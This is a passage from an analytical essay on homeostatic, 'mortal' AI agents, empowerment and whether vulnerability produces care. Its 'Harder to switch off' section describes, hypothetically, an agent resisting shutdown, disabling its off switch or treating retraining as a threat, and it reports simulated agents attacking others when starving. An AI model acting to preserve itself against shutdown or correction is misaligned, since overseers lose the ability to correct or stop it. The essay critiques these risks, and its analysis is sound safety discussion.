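The example shows that a single reward cannot express every goal, but not that a machine has to maintain itself to have a goal that such a reward cannot express, because an engineer can program in a limit on risk. Hamidi and Deacon also acknowledge that they have not shown how anything like an autogen could work in a brain, and they consider their minimal notion of agency necessary but not sufficient for a theory of human agency.

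Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, make a more practical proposal. They want artificial agents to be *homeostatic*, which means that they act to keep their own condition within safe bounds, and mortal, so that some failures are final. They expect such agents to cope better with new situations and to care more about others. Their argument has four main steps:

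1. An embedded agent's sensors, limbs and decision-making are part of the world, so the world can damage them.
2. To last in a changing world, the agent should keep as many future options as possible under its control.
3. Doing this over long periods requires an understanding of causes that carries over to new situations.
4. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so it pays to help them stay capable. As the agent comes to rely on them, it may treat them as part of itself.

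The quantity in the second step is *empowerment*, the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. If an agent can choose among four doors, each leading reliably to a different room, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Empowerment is zero if the agent is dead, or if every door leads to a random room so that the agent's choice makes no difference.

The weakest step in the argument is the last, from needing others to caring about them. Tigers and deer are both mortal and homeostatic, but tigers still kill deer. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that harming others is often short-sighted in a world where losses are permanent. That is true when the parties need each other, but a machine that needs electricity and spare parts might one day get both without people.

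Their own evidence also suggests that vulnerability is not enough to produce care. They cite an experiment with pairs of simulated agents that each had to keep themselves alive. Agents that could only observe a partner's condition did not help. They helped only when the designers made the partner's condition part of the agent's own drive. In another simulation, an agent gave up some of its freedom of action so that a pet could move around more, but the designers had included the pet's states among those the agent took into account.

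### Harder to switch off

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". By their definitions, an agent that is switched off for good has no empowerment, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to disable the switch. They also hope that such agents will be wary of anything irreversible, and they describe the agent's own end as infinitely irreversible. The caution that is supposed to make the agent safe would therefore apply most strongly to its own shutdown. The agent could also see retraining as a threat if it would leave the agent with fewer options.

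They answer that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be even more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares people's priorities. The second claim assumes that the drive to persist will lead to shared priorities, which the experiments on care fail to show.

Masumori and Ikegami hope for something similar, an "ecological" form of alignment in which machines that cooperate with society get the resources they need to survive. But their own simulation shows the risk of relying on this incentive, which is weakest when the agents' survival is at stake. The agents often shared when food was plentiful, but when two agents faced starvation, three of the eight models attacked in at least half the trials.

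*On the possibility of deep alignment* describes a limit on the danger from truly motivated AI. It argues that real motivation requires *mortal computation*, in which the software cannot outlive its particular hardware. Ordinary AI systems gain much of their power from copying, since what one copy learns can go into all the others. A machine with mortal software could not do this, so it would be harder to scale up. The paper grants that truly motivated AI could be self-interested, but considers this a more tractable problem, because people can at least try to teach values to something that can value things. Parents and schools do this with children, but children already depend on other people and usually want their approval.

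A machine designed without a need to maintain itself may still protect itself as a means to some other goal. But its designers can change that goal, or instruct the machine to accept being switched off, without working against a need on which all its other goals depend.

Machines can also do some of their own upkeep without being designed to put survival first. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, and stops when someone presses the off switch. According to the borrowed-goals argument, even its goal of recharging belongs to its designers, and they were free to let the switch override that goal.
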